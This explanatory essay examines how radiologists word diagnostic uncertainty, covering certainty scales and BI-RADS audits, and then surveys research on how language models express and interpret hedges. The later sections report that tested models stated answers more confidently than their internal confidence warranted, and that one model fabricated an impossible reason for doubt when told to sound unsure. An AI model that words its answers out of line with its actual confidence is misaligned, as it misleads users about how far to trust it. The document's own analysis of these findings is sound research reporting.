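The curves depend on the survey, and Wang and colleagues' description of it is puzzling. They say radiologists assigned "possibly" to several probability ranges, with shares of 4.9% for 0–5%, 17.6% for 10–25%, 16.9% for 25–75%, and 0.7% for 75–90%. These shares add up to only about 40%, so they can't be the full distribution of what radiologists think "possibly" means.

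The four percentages make sense if the survey instead named a level of certainty and asked for a phrase. The 2019 survey of preferred phrases did that, and it also had 142 respondents. The percentages then correspond to 25, 24, 7 and 1 people. On this reading, radiologists chose "possibly" 57 times, 44% of them for the 10–25% level and 42% for the 25–75% level.

The curves would then describe when radiologists say they would choose a phrase, not how referrers interpret it. This matters most for phrases the two groups interpret differently. Suppose 75% of patients have the disease when a radiologist writes "consistent with". The phrase is overconfident by the radiologists' own meaning of more than 90%, but slightly cautious for a primary care doctor who reads it as 70%.

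### When another report stands in for the truth

Wang and colleagues used CT reports as their standard of truth and counted hedged reports as fractions of a case. The fraction was the share of the CT phrase's own probability curve that lies above 50%, so a CT report with "may represent" counted as roughly half a case of the disease.

That is a reasonable compromise when few CT reports are uncertain, but for pneumonia many are. *The Clinical Utility of Chest Radiography for Identifying Pneumonia* (2019), an earlier analysis of the 2,411 visits, found that 21.7% of the CT reports were uncertain. The share of pneumonias that X-rays detected depended heavily on how uncertain reports were counted. It was 59.6% when uncertain X-rays counted as positive and uncertain CTs as negative, and 13.4% when the choices were reversed.

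CT is also an imperfect test for infection, because it shows inflamed or fluid-filled lung but not the germ responsible. If the CT radiologist hesitates to call something an infection, the X-ray radiologist who called it one will look overconfident. The two reports may not be independent, since a radiologist reading a CT can usually see the earlier X-ray report.

The patients were also unusual. Wang and colleagues started with records for about 70,000 people but got only 2,662 usable pairs. Doctors are more likely to order a CT right after an X-ray when the X-ray was inconclusive or the patient is very ill, so "likely pneumonia" might be right more often or less often in the many patients who never had a CT.

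### Errors in reading the reports

Wang and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3 8B, to pull out each disease and the phrase attached to it from all 5,324 reports. On about 150 reports that people had labeled, the model was right 97% of the time for X-rays and 91% for CTs. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same reports to improve the system.

Random errors in the CT labels would also make strong phrases look too confident and weak ones too cautious. If 80% of patients with a "likely" report have the disease and 9% of the CT labels are reversed, the observed frequency falls to about 75%. At the same error rate, the observed frequency for a weak phrase rises from a true 20% to about 25%.

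A study of heart scans suggests that such errors may explain only a small part of the disagreement between two tests. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model to extract how narrowed each coronary artery was from CT reports. Its grades differed from those of experts who read the same reports for 10.2% of arteries, nearly always by one grade. The researchers also compared the CT reports with angiography, a more accurate test in which doctors inject dye into the arteries. Among the arteries that experts had also checked, the two tests disagreed about serious narrowing in 42, and the model had extracted the CT result correctly for 38 of them. But a grade of narrowing is easier to extract than a certainty phrase, so Wang and colleagues' smaller model may have made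 more errors with the hedges.

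## Has standardising the vocabulary worked?

Several hospitals have introduced certainty scales since 2009, which state the probability each phrase stands for. A scale can remove much of the guesswork for researchers who check "likely" against outcomes and would otherwise have to work out what probability the radiologist meant. Radiologists at these hospitals use fewer phrases than before, but many ignore the scale, and there is little evidence that it makes reports more accurate or easier to understand. Breast imaging has a stricter system, in which each category has a range of cancer risk and a recommended action, and centres check the results. That system has a better record but would be hard to copy for most diagnoses.

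### Five terms at Memorial Sloan Kettering

Radiologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York developed this scale in 2009:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| "consistent with" | above 90% |
| "suspicious for" or "probable" | about 75% |
| "possible" | about 50% |
| "less likely" | about 25% |
| "unlikely" | below 10% |

*How sure are you, doctor?* (Panicek and Hricak, 2016) explains that the center includes the scale in each radiology report so that readers can look up the phrases.

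Wibmer, Vargas and colleagues (2014) tested the scale on MRI scans of men with prostate cancer. Radiologists judged whether the cancer had grown through the capsule around the prostate. All the men later had the prostate removed, so pathologists could check each judgement. The researchers compared 396 reports from 2007, before the scale was introduced, with 213 from 2011.

The radiologists used far fewer expressions of certainty after the scale was introduced. In 2007 they used 49 different ones. In 2011 they used one of the scale's terms in 85% of reports, and in the rest they described the tumor's position against the capsule without a certainty term. A later journal version of the study, with 254 patients before the scale and 211 after, gives the number of expressions used before the scale as 38, as does Vargas (2015) in *US perspective*.

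The new terms also put patients in roughly the right order, with an area under the curve of 0.848, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that if you picked one man whose cancer had broken through the capsule and one whose cancer hadn't, the first would have the stronger phrase about 85% of the time, counting ties as half.

But the researchers didn't report the same measure for 2007, so the result can't show that the scale improved accuracy. In the journal version, they conclude that accuracy was similar to what earlier research had found for prostate MRI. Cuna and colleagues suggest, based partly on this study, that certainty scales could make diagnosis more accurate. But the study found only that stronger phrases went with more disease, which could have been just as true of the old wording.

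The area under the curve also can't show whether the scale's percentages are right, because it depends only on the order of the phrases. Suppose equal numbers of men received each of the five levels, and the cancer had broken through in 60%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of them, from the strongest phrase to the weakest. The area would still be a fairly good 0.78, but breakthrough would be far rarer than stated at every level except the lowest.

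The more certain benefit is that a hospital can now check how often each phrase is right. Vargas argues that the scale made it possible to measure the performance of prostate MRI more objectively. When 396 reports used 49 different expressions, each expression had about eight patients on average, too few to measure how often it was right. The five-level scale gave about 36 patients per level, even in the smaller 2011 group.

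### A voluntary scale in Boston

A hospital committee in Boston drew up a scale that listed recommended phrases and phrases to avoid. Twelve radiologists volunteered to try it. Over 22 weeks, recommended phrases made up 86% of their certainty phrases, up from 80% in the same weeks a year earlier. The change was statistically significant for eight of the twelve. It was small, partly because these radiologists already used mostly recommended phrases.

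A larger study followed abdominal radiologists from April 2019 to March 2021. They could add the scale to the end of any report, and 81,281 of their 124,501 reports contained a certainty phrase. Among reports with such a phrase, the share that included the scale rose from 3.6% one month after the launch to 40.1% by the end of the study, so most still lacked it. The researchers call the rise 13-fold, although the two percentages give an 11-fold increase.

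Radiologists varied widely in whether they included the scale, with odds ranging from one hundredth to 26 times those of a reference colleague. The odds were 62% lower for X-rays than for CT scans. They were 4.5 times as high for reports with recommended phrases as for those without, so the scale was most often missing from reports with less standard wording.

A direct request from the hospital didn't produce uniform wording either. More than a third of the COVID-19 reports that Hammer and colleagues followed up contained neither of the two requested phrases.

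The researchers in the abdominal study recommend building the scale into report templates. Health Imaging's *The new 'normal'* describes a similar approach at Brigham and Women's, where templates for abdominal CT and MRI filled in "normal" for each organ by default and radiologists had to select any other phrase themselves. After nearly a year, senior radiologists used "normal" in 59% of cases, up from 49%. An automatic scale would reach more readers than a voluntary one, but radiologists would still have to choose phrases that match it.

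Most doctors like the idea of a common vocabulary. In *Communication in radiology*, the survey at a Brazilian cancer center, 86% of referring doctors were receptive to one. Radiologists were less enthusiastic, with 28% only partly receptive and 4% opposed. Trainees and experienced specialists were about equally receptive, so a hospital can't count on resistance disappearing as older radiologists retire.

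Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's, still teaches the scale to its radiologists and trainees. It opened the course, *Diagnostic Certainty Scale* (Shinagare, 2021), again in September 2025.

### More confident wording in Karachi

Aga Khan University Hospital in Karachi, Pakistan, held two teaching sessions on certainty phrases, in February 2022 and September 2023. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* counts the phrases in CT and MRI reports before the teaching and a month after each session.

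| Reports | High-certainty phrases | Intermediate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 before the teaching | 23 | 52 | 7 |
| 50 after the first session | 19 | 26 | 2 |
| 50 after the second session | 26 | 28 | 3 |

The paper describes a shift toward high-certainty phrases, whose share rose from 28% to 46%. But radiologists used slightly fewer of these phrases per report, down from 0.58 to 0.52. The share rose mainly because they used fewer intermediate phrases, which fell from 1.3 per report to about 0.6.

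The paper treats this as an improvement in diagnostic confidence. Nobody compared the reports with the patients' final diagnoses, so we don't know whether the confidence was justified. Replacing "may represent pneumonia" with "pneumonia" improves a report only if patients with the same findings nearly always have pneumonia, and otherwise it hides real doubt.

### A national scale

A referrer who receives reports from several hospitals might have to learn several scales. In 2025, an expert panel of the American College of Radiology proposed a common one. According to Waite and colleagues, this "2025 Certainty Scale" uses "very likely" for a probability above 95%, "equivocal" for 25–75%, and "unlikely" for a low probability. The panel believes that universal use would reduce errors caused by misunderstood reports. An academic task force led by DeSimone, Deng and colleagues (2026) also proposes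 standardisation, among other measures, in *Diagnostic Uncertainty & Improving Diagnostic Certainty in Radiology*.

Universal use is a long way off if radiologists at other hospitals behave like those in Boston. The ACR panel's middle range is also very wide. Suppose a radiologist can tell that 50 patients each have a 30% chance of disease and 50 others each have a 70% chance. On Sloan Kettering's scale, "less likely" and "probable" would convey most of the difference. On the panel's scale, all 100 patients would be "equivocal", and the referrer would learn only that about half of them have the disease. The phrases' resolution, the measure of informativeness used earlier, would be 0.04 on Sloan Kettering's scale and zero on the panel's.

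How much this matters depends on whether radiologists can tell such patients apart. The COVID-19 reports suggest that they sometimes can't, but Makhnevich and colleagues' results for pneumonia suggest that they sometimes can.

### How breast imaging ties a category to a risk

The ACR's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, known as BI-RADS, uses numbered categories. *How to Read Your Mammography Report*, a guide for patients by the Radiological Society of North America and the ACR, explains that category 0 means the assessment is incomplete, while categories 1 and 2 are normal or harmless findings. The categories that express doubt about cancer each have a range of risk:

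| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | probably benign | 2% or less | another mammogram, usually in six months |
| 4A | low suspicion | above 2%, up to 10% | biopsy |
| 4B | moderate suspicion | above 10%, up to 50% | biopsy |
| 4C | high suspicion | above 50%, below 95% | biopsy |
| 5 | highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | biopsy |

"Probably" in category 3 means at least 98% likely, but "probable" on Sloan Kettering's scale means about 75% likely. A woman who read "probably benign" on her mammogram report in the second sense would think she had a one-in-four chance of cancer. She is less likely to make that mistake if she relies on the number and the recommended follow-up rather than the word.

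Each category comes with a next step, so the referrer doesn't have to convert a probability into a decision. Having to do that was a common worry among the doctors Westafer and colleagues interviewed.

BI-RADS also includes an outcome audit, a routine comparison of reports with later test results. US law requires mammography centers to follow up women with suspicious mammograms and compare the reports with the biopsy results. A center can then calculate the share of biopsied women in each category who had cancer. If 14 of 200 women in category 4A had it, the rate is 7%, which is within the category's range. If 30 had it, the rate is 15%, and the radiologists have probably put some women in 4A who belonged in 4B. They can review those images and adjust.

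National results fit the ranges well. In *ACR BI-RADS Assessment Category 4 Subdivisions in Diagnostic Mammography*, Elezaby, Li and colleagues (2018) analyzed biopsies from a US database for 2008 to 2014 and found cancer in 7.6% of 4A cases, 22% of 4B cases and 69.3% of 4C cases. The 4B and 4C ranges are wide and so fairly easy to meet, but the 4A range covers only eight percentage points, and the three rates are far apart. For category 3, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Cancer Yield and Patterns of Follow-up for BI-RADS Category 3*, found cancer in 1.9% of about 43,600 women who chose monitoring, just below the 2% limit.

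Across thousands of patients at many centers, these studies show that the cancer rate in each BI-RADS category approximately matched the manual's range. Neither study had a comparison group without BI-RADS, so they don't show that it made radiologists more accurate. The percentages in a certainty scale, by contrast, are instructions about when to use a phrase, and a radiologist can follow them sincerely and still be wrong about how likely patients are to have the disease.

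BI-RADS also has an uptake problem. In Elezaby and colleagues' data, radiologists had specified A, B or C for only a third of category 4 mammograms. Without the letter, "category 4" covers any probability of cancer from just over 2% to just under 95%, a wider range than "may represent" has on the Boston scale. Radiologists may skip the letter because women in category 4 usually have a biopsy whichever letter applies. But the letter matters when the biopsy finds no cancer. That result is reassuring after a 4A, but after a 4C it raises the question of whether the needle missed a tumor.

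The ACR also had to revise the system's wording in 2025, after more than a decade without a major update. Radiologists had used category 0 even when they needed only a woman's old mammograms from another center, but the standard text called for "additional imaging evaluation". Dana Smetherman, the ACR's chief executive, told Radiology Business in *ACR outlines key changes in the new BI-RADS guidelines* that referrers could think the patient had to come back for more images. The new manual has one statement for when radiologists need old mammograms and another for when they need new images.

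Applied Radiation Oncology's *ACR Releases BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) lists further changes. Where practical, the manual now orders descriptive terms from least to most suspicious. Radiologists describe calcifications (tiny calcium deposits) by how they look rather than by the kind of tissue they presume underlies them. The manual also has a full section on mammography with contrast dye. It grew from 696 pages to 896, which suggests that standardizing the imaging of even one organ takes a lot of work.

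### Why other diagnoses are harder

Breast imaging has unusual advantages for standardising vocabulary. Radiologists are mainly looking for one disease, a biopsy can usually settle whether it is present, and screening produces a huge number of similar images. By contrast, an opacity on a chest X-ray could be pneumonia, a collapsed part of the lung, bleeding or cancer, and if the patient recovers on antibiotics, the doctors may never learn which it was.

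Measuring the risk of a rare outcome also requires many patients. Suppose radiologists want to show that a new "probably benign" category carries less than a 2% risk of cancer. If they follow 100 patients and find one cancer, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 5.4%. If they follow 1,000 patients and find 10 cancers, the observed rate is still 1%, but the plausible range narrows to about 0.5–1.8%, which is below the limit. They would need a similar number of patients for each new category, and for each group with a very different base rate.

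The ACR has nevertheless extended the approach to other organs and conditions, including the ovaries, thyroid, liver and prostate. PE-RADS, a recent framework for blood clots in the lung, offers consistent terms, but much of the evidence about their effects is still to come. Axis Imaging News reports that the framework's designers expect to expand it as data emerge on how it affects patients and the use of resources.

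A referrer learns no more from a numbered category than from a certainty phrase unless the risk for each category has been measured. In one scheme for reporting masses, for instance, category 4 means "Suspicious. May represent malignancy." Replacing the radiologist's judgment with fixed features can also lose information, as happened with the Bangkok appendicitis rule.

### Do readers use a printed key?

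A certainty scale helps readers only if they apply its definitions. Wibmer and colleagues write that a referring physician "can undoubtedly understand" Sloan Kettering's phrases, but they didn't test any readers in their study.

The closest experiments come from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines its certainty phrases in much the same way. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities sentences from IPCC reports conveyed to them. Their answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even when they had access to them.

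Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) then ran a larger experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Members of the public again took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the numerical range appeared beside the phrase, their answers moved closer to the definitions, and they distinguished the phrases more clearly. The pattern was similar across countries and languages.

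A scale at the end of a radiology report is more like the separate definitions, particularly for a referrer who reads only the impression. Writing "likely pneumonia (75–90%)" in the impression would show that referrer the range. But the climate experiments don't prove that this would work in a hospital. The participants were lay people, and their views on climate change influenced their answers in the 2009 experiment. Referrers who read the same five phrases every day might learn the definitions without seeing the numbers each time. Researchers could test this by giving referrers the same reports with no key, a key at the end, or a range beside each phrase, and asking them for a probability and a next step.

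A number beside the phrase would help the reader understand the radiologist's opinion, but it wouldn't make the opinion more accurate. It might even make a rough guess seem more reliable than it is, since "75–90%" looks as if it came from counting cases. A hospital that prints such ranges therefore has a stronger reason to audit them.

### Explaining the doubt instead

Writing in October 2026, McCoubrie doubts that standardization can solve most of the problem. Standard vocabularies aren't widely used, grading systems such as BI-RADS apply to only some problems, and radiologists can discuss only so many patients in meetings with other specialists. McCoubrie prefers explaining the doubt in ordinary sentences, following advice from Hartung and colleagues. This suits patients who don't fit a category, and the radiologist can add an honest personal touch and invite discussion of the case.

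But a referrer who reads that the patient couldn't take a full breath still doesn't know how likely pneumonia is. One referrer might assume 50% and another 20%. Added words can also undo a reassuring phrase. The Karachi paper cites research by Rosenkrantz in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% for "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% for "benign cyst". The two descriptions differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of "although tumor not excluded", but a radiologist who writes freely has many chances to add such a qualification.

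Free-text explanations are also harder to audit. A hospital can find every report that says "likely pneumonia" and count how many of the patients had it. If each radiologist describes doubt differently, someone first has to decide what probability each description implies, which is the problem that led Sloan Kettering to adopt its scale.

Radiologists can use a standard phrase and still explain their doubt. They could write "Likely pneumonia (75–90%). The patient couldn't take a full breath, so partial collapse is the main alternative; a repeat X-ray would help." The referrer gets a probability, the reason for the doubt and a way to reduce it, and the hospital can still count how often the phrase is used. This makes the conclusion longer, and McCoubrie also wants reports to be concise. "Fracture" is enough when the X-ray plainly shows a broken wrist.

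## What do the uncertainty words of AI models mean, and how do people read them?

A radiologist at a hospital with a certainty scale can look up what "likely" is supposed to mean. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually write "probably" or "I think" without such a scale, and on almost any subject. But models are easier to study in one respect. A radiology report records the phrase but not the belief behind it, whereas researchers can compare a model's phrase with something close to a belief. They can ask the model the same question 20 times, each from a fresh start, or read the probabilities it computes as it writes.

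### Three measures of a model's confidence

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used these probabilities to measure confidence on multiple-choice questions. They scaled the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D to add up to 100%, so a model that gave C 46% counted as 46% confident in C.

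That doesn't work for open questions, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. For those, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, collected 20 further answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original. If a model writes that a painter was born in 1861, and 13 of the 20 further answers agree while seven give a different year, its confidence in 1861 is 65%.

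The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence and accept the percentage or phrase it gives. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which this was less accurate than reading the token probabilities, although another group got well-calibrated percentages on short questions with suitable prompts.

The three measures can disagree, and none of them guarantees that the answer is right. A model that gives the same wrong year 20 times is 100% confident by the agreement measure. In *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025), smaller models often assigned 80–100% confidence to wrong answers. Larger models such as GPT-4o were better calibrated but still overconfident on open-ended questions. Some of the malpractice cases showed that radiologists can also be certain and wrong.

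### Why the wording can differ from the confidence

Suppose a model gives 1861 a probability of 40%, 1862 a probability of 35%, and other years the remaining 25%. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model will write "1861" every time, and this procedure does not itself add "probably". The word appears only if it is a likely next token, which depends on how people wrote the texts the model learned from and which answers the developers rewarded in later training.

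The model also writes each answer separately. If 12 of 20 answers are something other than 1861, the researcher who collected them can see that disagreement, but a user who sees one answer cannot.

Habit can also make a radiologist's wording differ from their belief, as when a radiologist who thinks pneumonia is 70% likely writes "may represent". The usual complaint about radiologists is that they hedge too much, but tests of language models in 2024 and 2025 mostly found that the models hedged too little.

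### Do models hedge when they are unsure?

Yona and colleagues call an answer faithful if it sounds as sure as the model is. They give each claim a decisiveness score from 0 to 1, which is the probability a reader would give the claim judging only by the wording. They then compare it with the model's confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

If the model's confidence in the answer 1861 is 65%, answering "1861" without a hedge has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.65. "Probably 1861" would have a faithfulness of 0.95 if readers take "probably" to mean 70%.

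Faithfulness compares the model's confidence with the confidence a reader takes from its phrase, so the painter's real birth year doesn't affect it. Calibration depends on the facts, because it compares the phrase with how often claims made with it are true. A model that is sure of false claims can therefore be perfectly faithful and still mislead people.

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models and two GPT models on factual questions from two datasets, one with many obscure subjects. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, even when they gave different answers to the same question. When told to hedge if uncertain, they hedged some answers they were confident in and failed to hedge others they were uncertain about.

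Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 16 models and ten sets of questions that included mathematics, science and common sense. They weighted all levels of confidence equally, as the 2024 paper had, so that a model couldn't score well just because the questions were easy. A model that never hedges gets about 0.5 on this version of the score. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of four simple instructions to express uncertainty. The best instruction varied from model to model.

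Even the improved scores are poor. A model that made every answer sound 50% certain would score 0.75, because the gap between wording and confidence would average 0.25. With the simple instructions, no model reached 0.75 on any of the ten sets. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 also doesn't show that a model has started to hedge in the right places, because hedging slightly more in every answer could produce the same rise. The model would then resemble the radiologist who wrote "44% chance of disease" on every report and had no calibration error.

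A correlation between confidence and decisiveness is better evidence that the hedges are informative. Liu and colleagues compared the averages of the two across their tests and found no significant correlation for 14 of the 16 models. The exceptions were versions of Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3 that had gone through less of the usual later training than other versions of those models.

Some features of the method could make the models look worse or better than they are. Both papers excluded cases where the model declined to answer. In the 2024 tests, models declined about 1% of the time without instructions and 10% of the time when told to hedge, and "I don't know" may have been the most accurate answer. Both papers also used another language model to rate how decisive each answer sounded. On 300 short hedged answers, the ratings from the judge in *MetaFaith* had a correlation of about 0.67 with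 human ratings, compared with only 0.21 when the judge used the 2024 paper's scoring instructions. This weakens the 2024 paper's scores for hedged answers, but not its finding that models didn't hedge unless told to.

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, but its wording usually has no hedge or has one that doesn't reflect the variation. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and proposes a training method to address it.

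The newest models tested in *MetaFaith*, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, date from late 2024 and early 2025, so its scores can't show whether current models at the end of 2026 hedge more accurately.

Radiologists generally hedge far more readily than those models did. Callen and colleagues found an uncertainty term in about a third of report impressions. It is unknown whether radiologists' hedges match their private doubts any better.

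### Models and people put numbers on the same phrases

A model also has to interpret other people's certainty phrases, for example when it summarizes an article. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested this in much the same way as the radiology surveys. In the study, 94 people in the United States read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and rated how probable Maria thought it was, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The sentences used 14 different phrases and were about strangers, so that participants would have no opinion of their own. Ten language models then answered the same kind of question.

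The main measure was the chance that an answer matched that of a randomly chosen participant. The table shows this for some of the models, along with how far each model's average for a phrase was from the participants' average.

| Who answered | Chance of matching a random participant | Average distance from the participants' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 25.4% | 4.1 points |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 4.6 points |
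| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 5.6 points |
| A typical individual | 17.6% | 8.9 points |
| OLMo (7B) | 11.1% | 21.4 points |
| Gemma (2B) | 8.1% | 20.2 points |

Seven of the ten models matched the participants significantly better than the participants matched one another. The participants' answers were scattered, while the larger models tended to give something close to the typical answer every time, so the result doesn't mean that the models understood the phrases better than people do. Even someone who always gave the most popular answer for each phrase would have matched only 27.6% of the time. The measure is strict, because it counts 70% and 75% as a mismatch.

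Because readers assign different probabilities to "likely," a developer who relies on the average has the same problem as a hospital that does.

### When a model already has an opinion

Belem and colleagues then used statements that readers could recognize as true or false, such as claims about which city is the capital of Peru. They still asked what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement shouldn't have mattered. It affected people's answers slightly and the models' answers more. The six models that had agreed best with people gave numbers averaging 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. On another 400 statements about science, nine of the ten models again gave significantly different numbers for true and false statements, with gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

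The effect also appeared in ordinary writing. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two short passages with the same structure. One said scientists thought it "probable" that human activity was the main driver of climate change, and the other said they thought it "probable" that early vaccination increased the chance of autism. The first headline said scientists "conclude" that humans were the primary driver, while the second said only that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Neither headline reported how sure the scientists in the passage were, though a reader may well prefer a weak headline for the vaccine claim because it is false.

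Wallsten and colleagues found a related habit in human readers, who take "possible" to mean a higher probability when the event is common. In both cases "possible" was especially easy to shift, perhaps because the word itself fits a wide range of probabilities. The tasks differed, though, and the people in Belem and colleagues' experiment largely kept their own knowledge out of their answers. Nobody in the radiology surveys was asked to separate the radiologist's opinion from their own, so how well referrers do this is unknown.

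These experiments tested how models interpret phrases, which may differ from how they use them. A model could take "probably" to mean 70% in someone else's sentence and still use it for answers that it gives only 40% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly.

### What people believe after reading an answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured how people interpret a model's own wording. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers with the models' default explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers chose some questions on which the model had high confidence and some on which it had low confidence. They had access to the model's internal confidence, but the participants saw only the text.

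The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by the area under the curve (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model | Questions | Right answers | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | trivia, short answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

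The models' internal probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers were also less well calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

These models are old, and most of the participants had no expertise in the subjects. Referrers know medicine and have usually examined the patient, so their judgment of a radiology report probably depends less on how fluent it sounds.

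### "I am not sure", and the effect of length

In a second experiment, with another 179 people, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. For all three models, readers were least confident in an answer after "I am not sure" and most confident after "I am sure". People therefore rank first-person hedges in the intended order, as doctors generally do with the strongest and weakest phrases in radiology.

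Explanation length also affected readers' confidence, which was highest after long explanations (a median of 115 words with GPT-3.5), lower after short ones (34 words), and lowest when readers saw only the answer and the certainty phrase. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

An explanation of doubt in ordinary sentences, which McCoubrie prefers, can make a reader more confident just by being there, and it may have nothing to do with the real source of the doubt. One question in the experiment was about two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had the right answer, that they then have the same velocity, but it had been told to express doubt. It wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A radiologist who writes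 that the patient couldn't take a full breath is normally reporting something that happened, whereas a model can produce an equally plausible reason because someone told it to sound unsure.

The radiology surveys mostly tested phrases on their own, so they don't show whether longer reports also make referrers more confident.

### Do hedges change what people do?

To see what accurate hedges might achieve, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the second experiment using only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. For all three models, readers in this subset were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the default explanations.

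That is good evidence that accurate hedges would help readers judge answers, but it comes from sorting the data after the experiment. The researchers also chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence to suit the data, although they report that other cutoffs gave similar results. Because the hedges in the full experiment were unrelated to the model's confidence, participants could not learn to rely on them. Reliable hedges could have a larger effect over months of use.

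Matching the hedges to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own final answers more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

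A referrer who reads "possible pneumonia" can order a CT scan, and someone using a chatbot at home can often check another source. The participants had no way to check further, so the experiment probably understates how useful a hedge can be. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that hedges in ordinary language can reduce overreliance on models among people looking for information.

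The explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment opened with a first-person phrase, and many of the unsure ones added impersonal doubts such as "further research may be required to confirm this". The researchers didn't compare the two kinds, so the experiment can't show whether "I am not sure" works better than an impersonal phrase such as "it is unclear". This matters for the comparison with radiology because radiologists use impersonal phrases such as "cannot exclude" and "may represent".

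### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Two leading developers have published descriptions of how they want their models to express doubt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with the position of official bodies. It also asks Claude to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". The first request is about having the right degree of confidence, and the second is about expressing it accurately.

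Anthropic also objects to the kind of hedging that critics of radiology reports complain about. The constitution calls deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a form of dishonesty. It also lists unnecessary caveats and "wishy-washy" responses among the things that make Claude less useful. McCoubrie defines hedging as nearly the same fault.

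The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave. The October 27, 2025 version advises a model to express uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences. It recommends everyday language and tells the model not to give percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. If the model's best guess has a fair chance of being wrong, the model can write "I think", "I believe" or "It might be".

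Radiologists' experience suggests a weakness in the Spec's list, which gives three phrases for the same situation without a probability for any of them. Readers may well take "I think" to be stronger than "It might be", just as they take "likely" to be stronger than "may represent". Avoiding percentages by default also means leaving out the numerical ranges that helped readers in the climate experiments, although many of the doctors Westafer and colleagues interviewed didn't want percentages either.

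### When is a hedge the best answer?

The Model Spec ranks the possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each response is than the one before.

Suppose the five results are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and an answer has a probability *p* of being right. On average, a confident answer earns 4*p* points, a hedged answer earns 1 + 2*p*, and no answer earns 2. The confident answer is best when *p* is above 50% and no answer is best when it is below, so hedging is never the single best choice.

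If a confident wrong answer scores −6 instead of 0, hedging is best when the chance of being right is between 50% and 87.5%. OpenAI says that the stakes should affect how a model expresses doubt and that the ranking isn't a reason to avoid hedging, but it gives no weights.

In the Spec's examples, the grade for a hedge also depends on whether the answer is right. In one, the user asks for a hash, a string of characters computed from a piece of text. Saying "If I remember correctly" before a correct hash is a minor issue, while saying "I believe" before a wrong one is a violation. This standard is reasonable for a hash, which the model has either memorized or should leave to a tool, but it would penalize a well-calibrated model if applied to every question. Suppose a model's "I believe" answers were right 70% of the time and readers took the phrase to mean 70%. The wording would be accurate,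 yet 70 answers in 100 would have a minor issue and the other 30 would be violations.

### Stated aims and measured behavior

Both companies say that their models may fall short of these aims. Anthropic writes that training is difficult and Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec is partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior. The article also lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviors that often need different training techniques from the rest.

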